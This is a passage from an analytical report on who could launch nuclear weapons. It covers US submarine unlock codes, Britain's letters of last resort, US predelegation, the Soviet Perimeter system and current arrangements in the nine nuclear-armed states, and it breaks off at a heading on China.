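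The decision became public on 22 September 1994, when Defense Secretary William Perry announced the results of a wider review of nuclear policy. The Department of Defense's press release, *DOD Review Recommends Reduction in Nuclear Force* (1994), recommended "coded control devices" on all American nuclear weapons systems, including submarines, by 1997. NTI found compelling evidence that the Pentagon carried out the recommendation, and evidence from secondary sources that it finished in 1996 or 1997. Either year would have met the deadline.

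Perry's department also reported that the number of people with access to nuclear weapons or control over them had fallen by 70 per cent since 1988. Most of that reduction came before the submarines had locks, as the United States withdrew weapons from ships and foreign bases and closed more than three-quarters of its storage sites.

The new device that restrains crews at sea is an unlock code, which they receive with the launch order. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) explains that warheads for submarine missiles also have locks called permissive action links, but these are unlocked before the warheads go onto the missiles. Once the crew has checked the order, two senior officers take the firing key from a safe. If the president has chosen a limited strike, the code releases only certain missiles for certain targets.

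The lock moved the ability to launch ashore, though not to the president personally. Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the Pentagon's war room and alternate command centres, such as Strategic Command, hold all the codes in a launch order. A crew that received a message with the right codes would assume that it came from the president. In peacetime, if an order arrived without an earlier rise in alert, the submarines would surface to confirm that it was valid.

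This protection could disappear once a nuclear war had begun. Blair and colleagues describe a "universal unlock code" that frees every missile on every submarine and in every silo. A president who had just ordered a limited strike and expected to lose contact with his forces would have good reasons to release the code so that commanders could order further strikes. A submarine crew that then lost contact could decide on its own to fire all its missiles. Withdrawing the code would mean physically delivering new codes and equipment to each boat, and some boats might need days or weeks to reach port. The lock is therefore much better at stopping a crew from starting a nuclear war than from enlarging a small one.

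The 1992 committee also considered devices that could destroy a missile after launch. NTI found little public information about what happened to the idea. John Gower, a retired British rear admiral, says nobody can redirect or destroy a British missile after it leaves the submarine. Britain's missiles come from a pool shared with the United States, so American ones may lack such devices too.

### Britain's letters of last resort

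Gower (2019), in *United Kingdom*, describes the British system using only public information. He commanded two submarines and was later the British defence ministry's senior officer for nuclear policy. Only the prime minister can order a launch, but in a crisis he or she may name deputies to decide whether to launch if the prime minister is killed. Before submarines took over the strategic role in the late 1960s, the commander of the Royal Air Force's bombers could also release nuclear weapons as a last resort.

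A British launch order begins at one of several secure sites in and around London. Two operators handle the message at every stage. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain authenticate and decode it with two separate sets of cryptographic material. These steps resemble the American ones, but the message does not need to carry an unlock code, because British missiles have no permissive action links.

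Gower attributes the absence of locks to the government's plans for what should happen if it is destroyed. Britain is small enough that one overwhelming attack could kill the prime minister and every deputy and destroy the means of sending an order. Soon after taking office, each prime minister therefore writes a letter to the captain of each missile submarine, to be opened only if that has happened. The letter would be pointless if the captain needed a code from London to launch. Gower infers that each submarine sails with all the information it needs to launch against a wide range of opponents.

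The captain must first establish, without asking anyone by radio, that Britain has been destroyed. Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007) quotes the historian Peter Hennessy as saying that one of the last tests was to check over several days whether the BBC's morning radio programme *Today* had gone off the air. Gower describes the checks only as exhaustive and slow, and treats the BBC test as an anecdote.

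A veteran nuclear planner told Hennessy that the letter could give one of four instructions: place the submarine under American command, sail to Australia, retaliate, or use your own judgement. Gower dismisses published accounts of the letters' contents as fiction, because only the prime minister who writes a letter sees it. Both could be right if the planner was describing the options officials present to a new prime minister. James Acton, the physicist who wrote the Arms Control Wonk article, had heard senior naval officers suggest that a captain might use his own judgement even if the letter told him to retaliate.

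The letters are a form of predelegation if they order retaliation or leave the choice to the captain. They apply only after Britain has apparently suffered a devastating attack, so a captain who followed one correctly would not be starting a nuclear war. He could start one if he wrongly believed that Britain had been destroyed. The slow checks make that mistake much less likely than it was for Savitsky, who had only hours to decide in a failing submarine. A captain who ignored the checks would still need his officers' help, but nothing from shore.

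It is unclear when the letters began. Gower says that last-resort procedures have existed since Britain adopted submarine-launched missiles. Robert Forsyth, who served in the Polaris submarines that preceded Trident, recalls that no such letter was needed in his time and that it came in later. The government first made the procedures formally public in 2008.

### Bicycle keys and official answers

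In November 2007 the BBC programme *Newsnight* reported that the Royal Air Force had armed its nuclear bombs by turning a key like one for a bicycle lock. Smith (2007), summarising the report in *British nukes were protected by bike locks*, writes that this lasted until 1998, although Gower says that Britain's shorter-range weapons had gone by 1994. If the people guarding a bomb also hold its key, the key gives a distant government no control.

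Ministers had previously avoided the subject. In March 1995, while the Americans were fitting their own submarines with locks, Lord Kennet asked whether British Trident missiles would have them too, and who would control them. Lord Henley replied for the government that it did not comment in detail on command arrangements and that the deterrent was "fully operationally independent", according to Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament.

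*Newsnight* also reported that a submarine commander could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister. The Ministry of Defence said a little more after the report. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) quotes the ministry's argument that PAL-type safeguards were "not relevant" to Trident because a launch needed so many people. The ministry said a launch would take "key individuals from the boat's company of 150", and those in command on board would have to be satisfied that the prime minister had given the order.

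The US Navy had defended its own submarines in much the same way twenty years earlier, and both defences have the same weakness. The key individuals are a small part of the crew of 150, and they all live on one submarine. The ministry did not say how many key individuals there are. Gower's account identifies the captain and the two officers who authenticate the message. Somebody else presumably fires the missiles, so the minimum is probably four or five people.

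The submarine's missiles have had no targets set since 1994 and are now officially at several days' notice to fire. Gower calls the notice period a political signal of restraint and says nothing physical prevents a crew from getting ready to fire sooner.

### Forsyth and Gower on the captain's responsibility

Gower's article started an argument with Forsyth on the Nautilus Institute's website about what a captain should do with a genuine launch order. Forsyth had been second in command of a Polaris submarine in the early 1970s, according to openDemocracy's *It is the Trident submarine captain, not the UK PM*. He said that he and his captain had agreed not to fire unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack. If an order had arrived while the BBC was still broadcasting the radio soap opera *The Archers*, they would have paused, and might have broken radio silence to call home.

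Gower was appalled and called the agreement insubordination. He said it had left a gap in the defences of Britain and NATO whenever that submarine was on patrol. He pointed out that Britain assigned its weapons to NATO's defence, so a legitimate order might have come after an attack on an ally, even if Britain itself was untouched. A captain had no discretion to delay or refuse it. The BBC check applied only to the last-resort procedure, for when no order could come.

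They also disagreed about the law. Forsyth cited the Nuremberg principle that a superior's order does not relieve a person of responsibility if a moral choice was possible, and a similar rule in the statute of the International Criminal Court. The captain has to turn a key to permit the launch, so in Forsyth's view he has a choice, but he may not know what the targets are or why the prime minister has chosen them. Gower replied that this ignorance relieves the captain of responsibility, because ministers and their lawyers have facts that he cannot have. Gower thought this made the captain's position unique among military commanders.

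Forsyth's answer, in The Ferret's *Trident commanders ‘not legally responsible’ for nuclear attack*, was that the captain "is damned if he does not obey and may be damned if he does". Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, took a position between them in parliamentary committee evidence published by the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. He thought a politician should be the one to stand trial, but that the law needed clarifying for uses of nuclear weapons outside normal deterrence.

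Gower gives the better account of what the orders required, but Forsyth's disclosure is evidence of how officers behaved. It shows that a crew could add its own conditions to a launch order without anyone ashore knowing, since his superiors apparently never learned of the agreement. That private rule made a launch less likely. But on a submarine without locks, two senior officers could as easily have agreed privately on when they would fire without an order, though they would have had to persuade several others to help.

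### How many submarines were at sea

The United States had 41 missile submarines in 1980. According to a 1985 government report cited by Kelley, 66 per cent of them, or about 27 boats, were at sea and ready for operations. The fleet then shrank as larger Trident submarines replaced the older classes. By late 1993 it had 13 Tridents and six Poseidon boats, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Warner told the Senate in 1999 that the Pentagon had 18 Tridents and wanted to keep 14, the size of the force today (*Statement of the Honorable Edward L. Warner, III*).

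If the share of American missile submarines at sea is the same as in 1985, about nine are at sea at a time. Fewer are in position to fire immediately. In 2018 Blair said two were typically on launch-ready patrol in the Pacific, so the American total may be around four if the Atlantic is similar. Britain has kept at least one of its four missile submarines on patrol continuously since 1969.

| | 1980 | Now |
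|---|---|---|
| US missile submarines in the fleet | 41 | 14 |
| US missile submarines at sea (estimate) | About 27 | About 9 |
| Could a US crew launch without a code from shore? | Yes | No, unless it has already received one |
| British missile submarines in the fleet | 4 | 4 |
| British missile submarines on patrol | 1 | 1 |
| Could a British crew launch without a code from shore? | Yes | Yes |

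Each of these crews counts as one group, because nobody aboard could have launched a missile alone. In 1980 about 28 American and British crews at sea could have launched without help from shore. Today the two countries normally have one such crew between them. This count excludes the submarines of other countries, including China and India.

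## Revised instructions, Soviet launch control and public disclosure, 1964 to 1991

American submarine crews were able to launch without authority, whereas a small group of generals and admirals had conditional authority to launch without the president, under instructions Eisenhower approved in 1959. Kennedy never signed instructions of his own. But according to Blair (2014), in *MAD Fiction*, General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis, had no doubt that he could send the launch order himself if he lost contact with the White House. Lyndon Johnson removed any ambiguity in March 1964 by approving updated instructions, code-named "Furtherance".

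### Johnson's approval, March 1964

When the Joint Chiefs briefed Johnson on 4 March, they discussed who would decide if a commander could not reach him. Johnson's military aide noted that the power would go to the vice president or, if there was none, to McNamara, the secretary of defense. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, points out that this was not the legal order of succession. The vice presidency had been vacant since Kennedy's death, so the Speaker of the House was next in line. The arrangement favoured an official whom the commanders knew and already took orders from.

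At the same meeting, Johnson agreed to release American air-defence warheads to Canadian air forces after a surprise attack, or once the United States declared its highest state of alert. He approved the Furtherance instructions on 26 March.

*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (1964) summarised the new instructions, which kept the emergencies and most of the limits from Eisenhower's instructions. One emergency was an imminent missile attack from the sea. A commander could act against it without contacting the president if waiting to reach him would make it impossible to prevent the attack.

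The word "imminent" allowed a commander to fire first. A Soviet missile submarine near the American coast could have hit Washington within minutes, so there was little point in waiting for it to launch. But a commander who misjudged the submarine's intentions would have destroyed a Soviet warship with a nuclear weapon in peacetime. That was more likely to start a war than a mistaken shot at an airliner over North America.

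### The changes of October 1968

On 14 October 1968, during a day of meetings about Vietnam, McNamara's successor, Clark Clifford, asked Johnson to revise the instructions. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) list three changes:

- The existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked and the president was dead or missing. The new ones would allow a limited response, against one country or the other.
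- Commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The existing plan called for nuclear ones.
- Commanders would receive two documents where there had been one. Burr identifies the second as a summary of American nuclear agreements with other countries.

Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, called the revision essential and the existing orders "dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

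Rostow did not explain himself, but Clifford had just mentioned the possibility of a small or accidental attack. If a Soviet crew had launched one missile by mistake and destroyed Washington, the people authorized to treat it as a mistake would have been dead, and the surviving commanders would have had orders for total war against both the Soviet Union and China. Burr cites an estimate that the first American nuclear war plan would have killed 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China. Attacking China too would therefore have roughly doubled the deaths, although in 1968 China had no missile that could reach the United States.

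General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, had objected to that plan, saying it was "unfair" to attack China if China had done nothing. A later version let the president spare any country on the target list, but commanders acting in his absence apparently had no instruction to do so.

Burr calls the earlier response nearly automatic, but a commander still had to establish that the conditions existed, decide to act and send the order. The instructions left him little choice about the size of the attack or its targets.

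The 1964 and 1968 papers do not entirely match. Bundy named only the Soviet Union as the target of retaliation, and he wrote that a commander answering an assault on forces abroad could not strike Soviet territory. Bundy may have simplified the orders, or officials may have changed them between 1965 and 1967, when they corresponded about problems with Furtherance. Clifford may also have been describing the war plan that commanders would have carried out.

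The second change probably had the largest effect on how many people could have started a nuclear war. Under Eisenhower's instructions, a theatre commander facing defeat by conventional forces could have used nuclear weapons first. If the 1968 revision covered that case, he kept only the authority to respond to a nuclear attack or to stop an imminent one. Burr considers the change a step towards a policy of no first use. The meeting notes do not specify which conventional attacks Clifford meant, and most of the revised text is still secret.

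In November the Pentagon sent the new instructions to the commanders. Those responsible for continental air defence, Strategic Air Command, the Pacific and Europe also received rules for passing on their "personal authority" if they became unavailable. Under a rule of succession, a deputy has no authority until his chief is dead or out of reach, whereas under the delegation Ellsberg described in the Pacific, several officers at different levels would have held authority at once. But after an attack on communications, a deputy might wrongly believe that his chief was dead, and both could then have given orders.

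The list of successors is secret. One likely candidate was the general aboard Looking Glass, the command aircraft that Strategic Air Command kept in the air around the clock. Blair, who served in its unit in the early 1970s, recalls that nobody had much confidence that the aircraft would survive a nuclear attack or be able to transmit the launch order far enough.

### Central control in the Soviet Union

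Soviet leaders refused to predelegate, which Blair attributes to a political culture of control from the top. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how they kept the weapons away from the units that would fire them. For roughly the first decade, the industry that built the weapons also stored and assembled them. In 1958 a separate directorate of the Defence Ministry took over. The early long-range missiles stood on duty without warheads, and there is no sign that Soviet bombers flew patrols with nuclear weapons. Most Soviet crews therefore could not launch nuclear weapons in peacetime. The exception was naval crews, who took custody of their weapons when they went to sea, as Savitsky's did.

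This changed in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union began to keep missiles in silos with their warheads attached. Missile crews now had custody of complete weapons, and coded locks came only much later. Engineers designing a new command system aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but there is no way to test whether they succeeded.

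The main Soviet safeguard was a preliminary command from the national leadership. In peacetime the launch system could not physically carry out a launch order until it received this command, which opened the channels for the order but did not itself launch anything. From 1985 the leaders could send it from portable terminals called Chegets. Podvig thinks it almost certain that the general secretary of the Communist Party could not order a launch alone, and that the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, the military's highest body, had to take part in the decision.

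In the last Soviet years, the right to use nuclear weapons was still separate from the ability to launch them. According to Blair, quoted in *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), the president and the defence minister had the right, but the chief of the General Staff and the commanders of the forces together had the ability. The General Staff held the codes. A few senior officers acting together could have launched without the politicians, much as a few officers on an American submarine could have launched without the president.

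### Perimeter

Such tight control made the Soviet Union vulnerable to decapitation. If an attack killed the leaders and destroyed the General Staff's command post, thousands of intact missiles might never receive an order. In the 1970s, Soviet engineers devised a backup command system called Perimeter to prevent this.

In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) reconstructed a test of 13 November 1984 from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. The General Staff, in a simulated war room in Leningrad, activated a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a rocket at Kapustin Yar in southern Russia. The rocket carried a transmitter instead of a warhead, and in flight it relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which launched and flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

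In a war, the message activating the station would have included part of the codes needed to unlock the missiles. The station would then have monitored its links to the General Staff and used sensors to detect nuclear explosions. If the conditions for launch were met, it would have sent the order through a buried antenna to command rockets up to 600 miles away. The rockets would have flown across the country for about half an hour, broadcasting the order to missiles that could fire without any action by their crews.

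According to Lewis and Tertrais, Perimeter could order a launch only if the leadership had activated it, nuclear explosions had been confirmed on the country's territory, and all contact with the political and military authorities had been lost. Nobody in the system had launch authority until the leaders activated it, whereas American commanders had theirs every day, though they could use it only in an emergency.

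The main uncertainty is whether a human would have made the final decision. In 1993 Blair described the system as almost fully automatic, with a small team needed only for certain mechanical steps. But Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told an American interviewer that September that nobody had built the automatic trigger. He and his staff had designed one, with seismic, light and radiation sensors that would launch the command rockets if the leadership was dead or could not communicate. His superiors approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of a general. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes the interview.

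Soviet documents support Surikov. Podvig found that officials in the 1980s discussed switching on an automatic mode in a crisis and warning the enemy, but the idea had too little support and the system never operated that way. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, visited Perimeter's buried concrete bunkers in the early 1980s. A column in West Hawaii Today (2012) says a handful of duty officers in these bunkers might have had to decide whether to retaliate.

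The evidence therefore favours a human decision. The 1984 test is consistent with this, because it showed that the rockets could relay an order, whether a person or a machine had given it. It is unknown how free the officers were to withhold the order. They may have had to judge the whole situation, or only to complete a checklist and then send the order.

It is also unclear whether anything physical would have stopped the officers at the backup post from sending the launch order too early. Podvig notes that the threshold for the preliminary command was not especially high, since it was not an order to fire. A leadership that feared an attack might therefore have activated the post well before any explosion. A few relatively junior officers would then have been closer to being able to launch much of the Soviet arsenal than any American theatre commander was. If they followed the rules, they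 could have escalated a nuclear war but not started one, except perhaps after an accidental explosion that also cut their communications.

The United States had similar rockets, which it retired in 1991. Blair writes that six Minuteman missiles in Missouri carried radio transmitters, which only repeated an order that the missiles' crews had already received. If the president died, the United States relied on commanders who had received launch authority in advance.

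Perimeter was secret, so it did as little as Eisenhower's instructions to deter a decapitation strike. Yarynich later called the secrecy "utter stupidity".

### What the public knew before 1976

Americans had known since General Partridge's interviews of 1957 and 1958 that the head of continental air defence could fire without asking the president, but they knew much less about who else could. In the 1964 election campaign the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, proposed giving local commanders authority over small nuclear weapons. Johnson replied in September, six months after approving Furtherance, that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy privately warned him that this was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception". He suggested admitting that instructions existed for very specialised contingencies, but Johnson did not correct the record.

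The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975) found no legal limit on the president's power to delegate the decision. It suggested that a contingency plan for his death might be prudent, but could not establish whether one existed. Asked for the report, a Pentagon official replied that only the president could authorise nuclear use and that controls prevented any use without his authority. On the public evidence, two people had launch authority: the president and, if the old arrangement was still in force, the air-defence commander.

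At House subcommittee hearings on the subject in March 1976, Gerald Miller, a retired vice admiral, testified that the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) had delegated authority under "severe restrictions and specific conditions of attack". Lewis and Tertrais add that its commander had to keep trying to reach civilian leaders and could use only low-yield defensive weapons over American or Canadian territory and waters. They date the authority from 1965, though Eisenhower had granted the original version in 1956. It ended in 1992.

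Miller said he could not confirm reports that Eisenhower had delegated anything wider, and he seriously doubted them. He was wrong, even though he was an insider. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Gerry Miller* (1986), he recalled the conferences at which commands with nuclear weapons compared their targets. Either he had never learned of the instructions or he was protecting them. His testimony left the public count at two and gave it official support. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017), no foreign affairs committee of either house returned to the subject for 41 years.

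### Scholars and declassified papers

At a news conference in 1977, Ellsberg suggested that far more people, down to the rank of major, could have started a nuclear war, but he had no documents to show. "The Origins of Overkill", the historian David Rosenberg's 1983 article on American nuclear strategy under Truman and Eisenhower, drew on government records and gave firmer evidence of the wider policy. Readers could now add the senior commanders to the president and NORAD, which brought the total to several times the official count but still far below Ellsberg's.

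In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, also from 1983, Paul Bracken argued that a serious alert would spread control of weapons to more and more units, so that the president might function less as a trigger than as a safety catch on everyone else's triggers. On this view, the number of people who could fire in a crisis was not fixed, and the peacetime chain of command was a poor guide to it.

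Blair's *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) examined how easily an attack could break the network linking the president to his forces. By 1993 he was writing that variants of predelegation had lasted until at least the mid-1980s, and that both the American and the Russian military held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack. By his account, the headquarters staffs who kept the codes also had launch capability. He later described the officers with conditional authority as "senior and mid-grade generals and admirals", a broader group than the heads of the major commands.

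Peter Feaver, a political scientist, explained that the number of people who could have started a nuclear war kept changing because governments move between centralising and delegating control, depending on how quickly they might have to use their weapons and how civilians and the military get on. His *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) is a history of civilian control over American nuclear weapons, and Lewis and Tertrais credit him with the term "always/never" dilemma.

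Researchers had been asking for Eisenhower's instructions since 1989. On 20 March 1998 the National Security Archive published the first documentary evidence that presidents had predelegated launch authority, and a fuller release later that year showed what commanders could do in each emergency. In 2001 the government released the instructions themselves, which named several of the commanders and authorised the secretary of defense to order retaliation if he could not reach the president or a successor (National Security Archive, 2001). Rosenberg said the papers confirmed the basic facts. The documents supported a count of perhaps ten officials at the top but did not confirm Ellsberg's claim about majors.

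The record of the October 1968 meeting took longer to come out. The State Department's *Notes of Meeting* (1968), published in 2002, included Rostow's remark that "this was dangerous" but omitted the three paragraphs that explained what he was referring to. The full notes became public in 2012, nine years after the National Security Archive had asked for them. Related papers revealed the rules for passing on personal authority, so the count of people with launch authority had to include an unknown number of deputies. Most of the 1964 text was still secret, and Burr could not tell from the public record whether Nixon had kept the 1968 version or whether any predelegation survived.

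## Launch authority in the nine nuclear-armed states, 1991 to 2026

In the autumn of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union began taking nuclear weapons away from most of the soldiers, sailors and airmen who held them. No other change since 1945 has removed launch capability from so many people. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons and challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, made similar pledges eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin reaffirmed and somewhat widened them for Russia in January 1992. NTI estimates that these Presidential Nuclear Initiatives took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service.

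### The withdrawals of 1991

The American part covered all ground-launched theatre weapons overseas, mainly artillery shells and short-range missiles, and all tactical nuclear weapons on surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. Bush (1992) announced on 2 July, in *Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative*, that the withdrawals were complete. Gorbachev's pledges also covered Soviet ships and attack submarines, so a captain in Savitsky's position would no longer have had a nuclear torpedo.

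On 28 September 1991, the day after Bush's speech, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney ended the bomber alert, which the United States has never resumed. Since 1957, some American strategic bombers had been kept fuelled, loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to take off within minutes, with their crews living nearby.

Neither side could verify what the other had done, and the pledges were not legally binding. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, the United States alleges that Russia has not destroyed all the weapons it promised to. Russia objects to the American bombs that remain in Europe, which the initiatives did not cover.

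The number of people who could fire a weapon depends more on where it is kept than on whether it has been dismantled. An artillery crew hundreds of miles from a central depot cannot reach the warheads there, though guards and technicians still can. The reduction is therefore real even if the American complaint is right. It is also easier to reverse than destruction would have been, since a government that kept the warheads could send them back to its units in a crisis.

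### Whether American predelegation survives

The withdrawals reduced launch capability, but much less is known about what happened to the advance authority that American commanders had held since the 1950s. Blair wrote in 2018 that the government rolled it back at the end of the Cold War. In 2020 he attributed the change to President Bill Clinton and William Perry, dated it to around 1993, and added that they had left the launch codes with the military. If so, the headquarters staffs who lost conditional authority could still send a valid order.

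Other evidence suggests the rollback may have been incomplete. In 1998 sources told the *Washington Post* that "some elements" of predelegation still existed, but did not identify them. Lewis and Tertrais list no current American predelegation, but their survey covers only known procedures, and the government kept earlier predelegations secret for about forty years.

The nearest thing to an official statement is a 2016 report on strategic stability by the International Security Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the State Department. The board wrote that only a state's highest authorities can direct nuclear use and that "there is no pre-delegation of release authority", but it allowed a possible exception for arrangements for when senior political leaders cannot be reached.

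A policy that forbids predelegation except when nobody can reach the president would still let a commander retaliate after a decapitation strike, the main situation for which Eisenhower wrote his instructions. It would rule out the more dangerous part of the 1959 instructions, which allowed first use against a conventional attack.

The passage is also weak evidence of American practice because it refers to "the state" in general and does not name the United States. The disclaimer in the International Security Advisory Board's *Mutual Assured Stability* (2012) also says that the board does not speak for the government. It is most likely that American commanders no longer have authority to start a nuclear war in an emergency, but that some secret arrangement exists for retaliation if the president and his successors are dead or out of reach.

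### Who can order nuclear use

Lewis and Tertrais divide most nuclear-armed states into two groups. In the United States, Russia and France, an elected president holds launch authority and does not have to consult anyone. In Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel, a prime minister holds it and would normally share the decision with ministers or, in Pakistan, generals. China and North Korea fit neither group. The table starts from their survey, which describes arrangements in January 2019, and adds later changes.

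| State | Who can order use | Who else takes part | If the leader is dead or out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president | Advisers, who have no veto | The legal successor; any advance authority for commanders is secret |
| Russia | The president | The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff | The prime minister becomes acting president; Perimeter is a backup |
| Britain | The prime minister | One military and one civilian official, who authenticate the order | Up to three secret deputies, then the letters of last resort |
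| France | The president | The head of his military staff and the chief of the defence staff | The president of the Senate; emergency arrangements are secret |
| China | The Central Military Commission, under Xi Jinping, officially together with the Politburo | Staff officers who send and verify the order | No known procedure |
| Israel | The prime minister, with at least one other person | Probably the defence minister | An acting prime minister |
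| India | The prime minister, through a political council | The national security adviser, who probably authenticates the order | Alternate chains of command for retaliation |
| Pakistan | The National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | The chief of defence forces and other members | The foreign minister, then other civilians |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | A nuclear command body that he appoints | A strike under a plan fixed in advance |

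The American entry has not changed. In a 2024 report to Congress, the Pentagon reaffirmed that the president has sole launch authority, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which also cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with that arrangement. The advisers in the table may miss the emergency conference. Blair reported that, in exercises and in real alerts over missile launches by North Korea and others, officials often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none joined, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

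Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 still leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, but it remains unclear whether he can take it alone. As in Soviet times, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff help to prepare the permission to launch, and Lewis and Tertrais think that a launch may be impossible without them. They also ask whether Dmitry Medvedev, as president from 2008 to 2012, could have ordered a launch without the approval of Vladimir Putin, then prime minister. Russia has since begun an arrangement like NATO's. In 2023 Putin announced that he would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus under Russian control.

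Britain may have named deputies for its prime minister throughout the Cold War, but it suspended the practice afterwards and revived it in 2001. In June 2025 the government said it would buy F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission, in which allied pilots would drop American bombs. British pilots would need approval from both the American president and the prime minister. They would be the first British aircrew with a nuclear role since the Royal Air Force gave up its own nuclear bombs in the 1990s.

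In France, the head of the president's personal military staff reportedly confirms an order by entering his own code. A separate chain of officials, including a special unit of the Gendarmerie, checks that the forces carry out the president's order and nothing else. In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron proposed a debate on using French nuclear weapons to protect European allies, but said the decision would stay with the French president.

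Israel does not acknowledge that it has nuclear weapons and has published nothing about who could order their use. In 1991 the journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that the prime minister, the defence minister and the army chief of staff all had to agree, and that the head of the air force's agreement was later required too. Lewis and Tertrais could not establish whether this was accurate or still applied. A 2018 law lets the prime minister and defence minister begin major military operations without the full government in extreme circumstances, but its effect on nuclear decisions is unknown. In 2019 one man held both offices, so he could have decided alone unless the rules also required someone else's agreement.

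### Pakistan's new nuclear commander

Pakistan has changed its arrangements more than any other nuclear-armed state since 2019. Under a 2010 law, the National Command Authority had nine members: the prime minister, four other ministers and the four most senior officers. When the authority met to consider using nuclear weapons, the head of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the arsenal, joined them, making five civilians and five officers. Members were supposed to reach a consensus, but a majority was enough. Lewis and Tertrais wrongly say that the military had a majority, but they are probably right that the generals would have made the decision in practice.

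In November 2025 Pakistan adopted the 27th amendment to its constitution, which gave the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, the additional post of chief of defence forces, above the heads of the navy and air force. He now has full command of the Strategic Plans Division, according to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025). The online magazine South Asian Voices reported that Pakistan also abolished the post of chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, transferred its planning role to Munir, and created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command to oversee nuclear forces.

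The new commander must be an army general. The Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune reported that the prime minister can reappoint him for three more years on the recommendation of the chief of defence forces, that no court can hear a challenge to his appointment, and that the army's usual rules on retirement and removal do not apply to him. He reports through the army's chain of command, according to *Pakistan Army*, a briefing by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA).

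The prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority, so on paper a civilian leads the body that can order nuclear use. But one officer, the army chief, now commands the organisation that looks after the weapons, recommends whether its commander stays in post and outranks the other service chiefs who sit on the authority. A launch against the army chief's wishes was already hard to imagine before 2025. The amendment makes it easier to imagine a launch that he wanted and the prime minister opposed, because fewer officers outside his command would have to cooperate.

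The changes also complicate the rules on delegation. The 2010 law let the prime minister, after consulting the authority, delegate its powers to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs or the head of the Strategic Plans Division, "who may further sub-delegate the same to any employee". Pakistani planners had said in the early 2000s that they did not intend to delegate. The law did not specifically mention nuclear use, but a former official of the division has confirmed that the authority's employment committee sets policies for delegating the power to use nuclear weapons. The post of chairman no longer exists, and the head of the division now serves under Munir.

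Delegation would be most tempting for short-range weapons. In 2011 Pakistan first tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, which it built to stop Indian armoured columns that crossed the border. A Nasr battery would have to operate near the fighting, where Indian forces might overrun it or cut its communications. Headquarters would have to choose, as NATO did in West Germany, between risking sending the warheads and codes too late and giving front-line officers the ability to launch during a battle.

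Pakistani officials insist that control would stay at the top. In peacetime the missile forces do not hold the warheads, and a former official has said that the code that enables a weapon is split among three people. Splitting the code protects against one rogue officer, but it gives Islamabad control only if at least one of the three is not in the field with the battery. There is no public evidence that Pakistan has delegated launch authority over the Nasr missile, or that it has ruled out doing so in a war.

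### North Korea's automatic retaliation

Kim Jong Un's personal authority makes North Korea unusually vulnerable to a decapitation strike, and South Korea has openly planned for one. In 2019 Lewis and Tertrais speculated that North Korea might have arranged for its forces to fire if Pyongyang was destroyed and no order to hold back arrived. A law of September 2022 publicly set out a similar arrangement. It gives Kim all decisive powers over nuclear weapons, but also provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command and control system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance.

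The condition in North Korea's law is much looser than the one for Perimeter, the Soviet backup system, which required nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with the leaders. In North Korea, the command system only has to be in danger, even if the attack is not nuclear and Kim is still alive. A conventional air raid on a headquarters could qualify, and if the law is read literally, a cyberattack could too.

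The law does not specify who would decide that the condition had been met. "Automatically" more likely refers to a standing order to officers than to a machine, because crews would still have to prepare and fire the missiles. Such an order would in effect give those officers predelegated authority. They would be using it during an attack, with damaged communications and probably little idea of whether Kim was alive. North Korea is also the only nuclear-armed state that has not claimed to require two people at critical steps, although it may have such a rule in practice.

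North Korea's law is public, unlike the American and Soviet arrangements, so an enemy planning to kill Kim has to consider that his death might not prevent a launch. The law would therefore be useful to North Korea even if the country had no plan for launching after his death, so its text is better evidence of what Kim wants his enemies to believe than of what his officers can do.

### China's missiles and submarines

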